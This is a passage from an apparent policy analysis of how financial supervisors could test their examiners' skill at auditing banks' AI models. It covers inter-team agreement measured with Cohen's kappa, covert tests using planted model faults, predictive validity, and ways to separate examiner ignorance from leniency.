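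The auditors checked whether the agencies followed good practice in workforce planning, but did not assess what skills staff should have. They made 12 recommendations, which included collecting data on skills and measuring whether training worked. All 12 were still open in GAO's progress notes, the latest of which dates from November 2025. The CFPB had paused its work on them, and the Federal Reserve had supplied an assessment of skill gaps in one of its programmes. None of the recommendations involves testing anyone's judgement, so an agency could carry out all 12 and still employ examiners who miss serious faults.

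GAO reported in May 2025 that the OCC had issued 17 matters requiring attention related to AI since the 2020 fiscal year. The OCC issued none in a special review of seven large banks between 2019 and 2023. Many of the banks managed their models satisfactorily, but some had classed AI models as low risk, which could mean less frequent checks. All seven gave the OCC limited information on how they tested for bias. The examiners raised their concerns as observations and recommendations.

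The absence of formal findings could mean that the banks were sound, that the examiners missed faults, or that the OCC chose a gentle response. The examiners knew about the problems described in their observations, but they may have missed others. To narrow the explanations further, someone would have to know what faults the models contained before the examiners arrived, or at least have a second opinion on the models.

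### Comparing two teams

A second opinion is the cheaper of the two. For example, a supervisor could have two teams independently rate the same 50 AI systems.

| | Team B passes the system | Team B fails the system |
|---|---|---|
| Team A passes the system | 30 | 6 |
| Team A fails the system | 6 | 8 |

The teams agree on 38 of the 50 systems (76%), but they would agree on about 60% if they rated at random. Each team passes 36 systems (72%), so by chance both would pass about 52% (0.72 × 0.72) and both would fail about 8% (0.28 × 0.28).

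Cohen's kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, removes this chance agreement. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

kappa = (0.76 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.40

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The two teams achieved about two-fifths of the possible improvement on chance. With only 50 systems, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.7, so agreement could be anywhere from poor to fairly good. If one team fails a bank's system, the other would fail it only 8 times in 14.

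Kappa depends on the mix of systems. If the teams had both passed the same 38 systems and split on the other 12, with each team failing six, they would still have agreed on 76%, but kappa would have been −0.14. The supervisor would have seen that the teams never agreed that a system was bad. A useful exercise therefore needs enough bad systems, even if they are rare in practice.

The direction of the disagreements also matters. Each team passed six systems that the other failed, so neither was stricter overall, which suggests that they noticed different things or read the evidence differently. If team A had passed all 12 disputed systems and team B had failed them, team A would look lenient, or team B harsh. Kappa would then be 0.44, slightly higher than before, so a supervisor that looked only at kappa would miss the pattern. Agarwal and colleagues' comparison of state and federal bank examiners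 was informative because the disagreements mostly went one way.

Agreement also doesn't show that either team is right. Two teams that took the same course and use the same checklist may miss the same fault every time.

### Planting faults

A test with known answers avoids that problem. The testers build AI systems, or write files describing such systems, and put faults in some. One lending model might use a variable that stands in for race. Another might give rejected applicants reasons that have nothing to do with its decisions, and a third might come with a validation report written for an older version. The testers then compare the examiners' findings with the list of faults.

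Suppose a team finds 14 of 20 planted faults. Its detection rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 48% to 85%. A team whose true rate was 50% would find at least 14 about once in 17 tries, so the agency could not safely announce that its examiners catch most faults. Finding 56 of 80 would give the same rate with a narrower interval, about 59% to 79%. Building 80 realistic faults would cost a lot, which is one reason for supervisors to share test material.

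The test also needs sound systems, or examiners could get a perfect score by failing everything. Suppose two teams each review 20 faulty systems and 20 sound ones. Team A fails 14 faulty systems and 2 sound ones. Team B fails 18 faulty systems but also 12 sound ones. Because Team B fails 60% of sound systems, a bank would learn little from its verdict. Representatives of three private-sector organisations told GAO that inexperienced examiners might burden firms with unwarranted examinations and supervisory actions. False alarms would also discourage banks from using good models, which matters to a supervisor with a promotion mandate.

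Other inspectors already face tests of this kind. At airports, software inserts false images of guns and bombs into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices. Governments also send people through checkpoints with hidden objects. ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover testers had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past American screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, a failure rate so high that even this small sample was enough to show a problem.

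GAO has tested a safety regulator in the same way. In 2007 its investigators invented a company and got a licence for radioactive materials from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 28 days, without anyone visiting the company. They withdrew a similar application to a state regulator that planned to visit first. In a later round, which GAO reported in 2016, investigators applied with three invented companies and got one licence. These tests measured whether officials checked an applicant's story, which is simpler than judging an AI model, but they show that outsiders can test a regulator without its staff knowing.

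Secrecy is worth the effort because people often work harder when they know they are being tested. In a study published in 1985, American researchers hid prepared urine samples among the ordinary samples sent to 13 drug-testing laboratories. The laboratories missed many of the drugs, and the researchers suspected that laboratory staff took more care with samples they knew were tests. An examiner who knows that a file contains a planted fault will likewise keep searching until they find one.

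Covert tests of AI supervision would be hardest to run inside a real bank, because nobody should plant a discriminatory model that would harm real loan applicants. Supervisors could instead put invented cases into work that examiners do from documents, such as licence applications and reviews of models before launch. A willing bank could also host a copy of a faulty model that made no real decisions. An outside auditor should choose the faults, because an agency that wanted a good score could choose easy ones. The auditor would also need to change them regularly, or examiners would learn which ones to look for.

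### Whether poor ratings come before failures

Planted faults include only problems that the testers can imagine. Another test, of what statisticians call predictive validity, is whether the systems that examiners rate poorly later cause more harm. In bank supervision, which has a long record to draw on, the economists Rebel Cole and Jeffery Gunther compared examiners' ratings with a statistical model that used banks' accounts to predict failure. The model usually predicted better once a rating was more than about six months old. Examiners' judgements of AI could become outdated even sooner, since a firm can retrain an AI model in a week.

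Comparing ratings with later harm can also understate an examiner's skill, because firms may act on the ratings and prevent the harm. Suppose examiners rate 200 AI systems and call 40 of them poor. If nobody acted on the ratings, 8 of the 40 (20%) would cause serious harm within two years, as would 8 of the other 160 (5%), so the ratings contain real information. But if firms respond to the poor ratings by fixing 6 of the 8 dangerous systems, only 2 of the 40 (5%) cause harm. Both groups then have the same rate of harm, and the ratings look worthless even though they helped prevent it.

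To get round this, a supervisor could collect files on models that firms launched several years ago, remove anything that reveals the outcome, and ask today's examiners to rate them. The cases would have to be obscure, because an examiner who recognised a famous failure would need no skill to rate it poorly. The files would also have to be detailed enough to contain warning signs, and many firms probably kept thin records.

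Tracking American examiners' non-binding observations would also help, because banks can leave the faults these identify uncorrected. But banks will tend to ignore the observations they consider trivial, and they may be right. If so, a low rate of harm among ignored observations would not show that the examiners' other warnings were poor.

### Telling ignorance from leniency

An examiner may miss a fault through ignorance, or notice it and leave it out of the report to please a superior who wants more AI adoption. The bank receives the same clean report in both cases, so the report can't show whether the promotion mandate or poor training is to blame.

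Planted faults can separate the two if testers record both what examiners found and what they reported. Suppose testers give examiners at two agencies two sets of 20 serious faults, similar in difficulty. One set is part of an open exercise in which no firm has anything at stake, and the other is hidden in ordinary casework. The table shows what happens to the faults up to the final report.

| Number of faults out of 20 | Agency A | Agency B |
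|---|---|---|
| Found in the open exercise | 8 | 17 |
| Noted during ordinary casework | 8 | 15 |
| Included in the examiner's draft report | 7 | 8 |
| Included in the final report | 7 | 7 |

Both agencies report 7 of 20 faults to firms. Agency A's examiners report nearly every fault they find, but they find few, so they need training or better tools. Agency B's examiners can find 17 of the 20 and note 15 in their casework, but they leave 7 of those out of the draft that goes to their manager. More training would do little for agency B, whose leaders would have to find out why examiners leave out faults they have already noted.

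The last row matters because managers can change a report. FDIC examiners told GAO that managers had overridden their assessments of banks without consulting the examination team or giving adequate support, according to American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*. If the drafts listed 15 faults and the final reports 7, the managers would be responsible for the gap, but the supervisor would see it only if it had kept the drafts.

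False alarms also help distinguish poor understanding from leniency. An examiner who does not understand AI will tend to pass faulty systems and fail some sound ones, while a lenient examiner will pass faulty systems but seldom fail a sound one. Suppose two examiners each fail 10 of 20 faulty systems, but one also fails 6 of 20 sound systems and the other fails none. The first probably needs training, and the second may be too lenient.

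The method has several weaknesses:

- Examiners who expect someone to read their notes may stop writing down faults they do not plan to report. Logs of the tests they ran and the files they opened would be harder to tidy, but would show only where they looked.
- An examiner who wants to please can avoid looking. A gap between the open exercise and the casework notes could reflect that, or simply a shortage of time.
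- Leaving out a fault can be correct. Under the 2026 American rules, many weaknesses no longer justify a formal finding, so the planted faults must be serious enough that the rules clearly call for one.
- Examiners sometimes lack the power to look. American law does not let the NCUA examine the outside companies that supply credit unions with AI, for example, and no amount of skill would make up for that.

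Even a clear gap between the faults examiners note and those they report would not prove that a promotion mandate caused it. Staff who supervised Silicon Valley Bank described holding back because they expected to need more evidence, and the Federal Reserve had no adoption target. To isolate the mandate's effect, testers could add planted faults to the experiment described earlier, in which a random half of the examiners hear that the agency will publish its progress on AI adoption. If both halves noted 15 faults but the half that heard the message reported 8 and the other half 13, the message would have made examiners more lenient. If the half that heard it noted fewer faults, the message would have discouraged them from looking.

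### Whether promotion work builds skill

There is little evidence on whether promotion work makes examiners more competent, either by giving them access to firms' systems or by attracting specialists to the agency.

Over two-thirds of the staff in GAO's focus groups said they had learned their technical skills on the job, and some mentioned working with the firms they supervise. But ordinary examinations also provide that contact. In the Cambridge survey, only 10 of the 130 regulators named reluctant or unresponsive firms as an obstacle to monitoring AI, while 70 named a lack of expertise. Most financial supervisors can demand documents, so they may not need firms' goodwill. The survey result is not conclusive, since a regulator may not know what a firm has failed to mention.

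Promotion may help more with recruitment. Of the 30 job advertisements GAO reviewed, only three required knowledge of financial technology. Two were for the heads of the OCC's and the NCUA's financial technology offices, which also deal with industry, and the third was for the head of the FDIC's emerging technology section. The SEC's innovation hub also provides expertise to the rest of the agency, according to GAO. Some specialists may find such offices more attractive than examination teams. But examiners in the focus groups said they did not have enough in-house experts to consult, so hiring specialists into a central office had not met the need. Testing work can also attract specialists, as Britain's AI Security Institute has shown, though on a budget that few supervisors could match.

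A supervisor could test whether promotion work builds skill by randomly assigning some examiners to three months in its innovation office and others to three months of training or extra examinations. The second group is needed because almost anyone learns something in three months. Both groups would then look for planted faults. To reliably distinguish a detection rate of 70% from one of 80%, each group would have to judge about 290 faults, or roughly 20 each for 15 examiners. The groups would need to be larger if some examiners were much better than others.

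The supervisor should record how many faults examiners find as well as how many they report. Suppose that examiners back from the innovation office find 16 of 20 faults and report 11, while the others find 14 and report 13. The placement would have made them better at finding faults but less willing to report them. The supervisor would expand the scheme if it tested only knowledge and close it if it counted only reports. If the unreported faults were mostly at firms the examiners had helped, the supervisor could keep the placements and send those examiners to inspect other firms.
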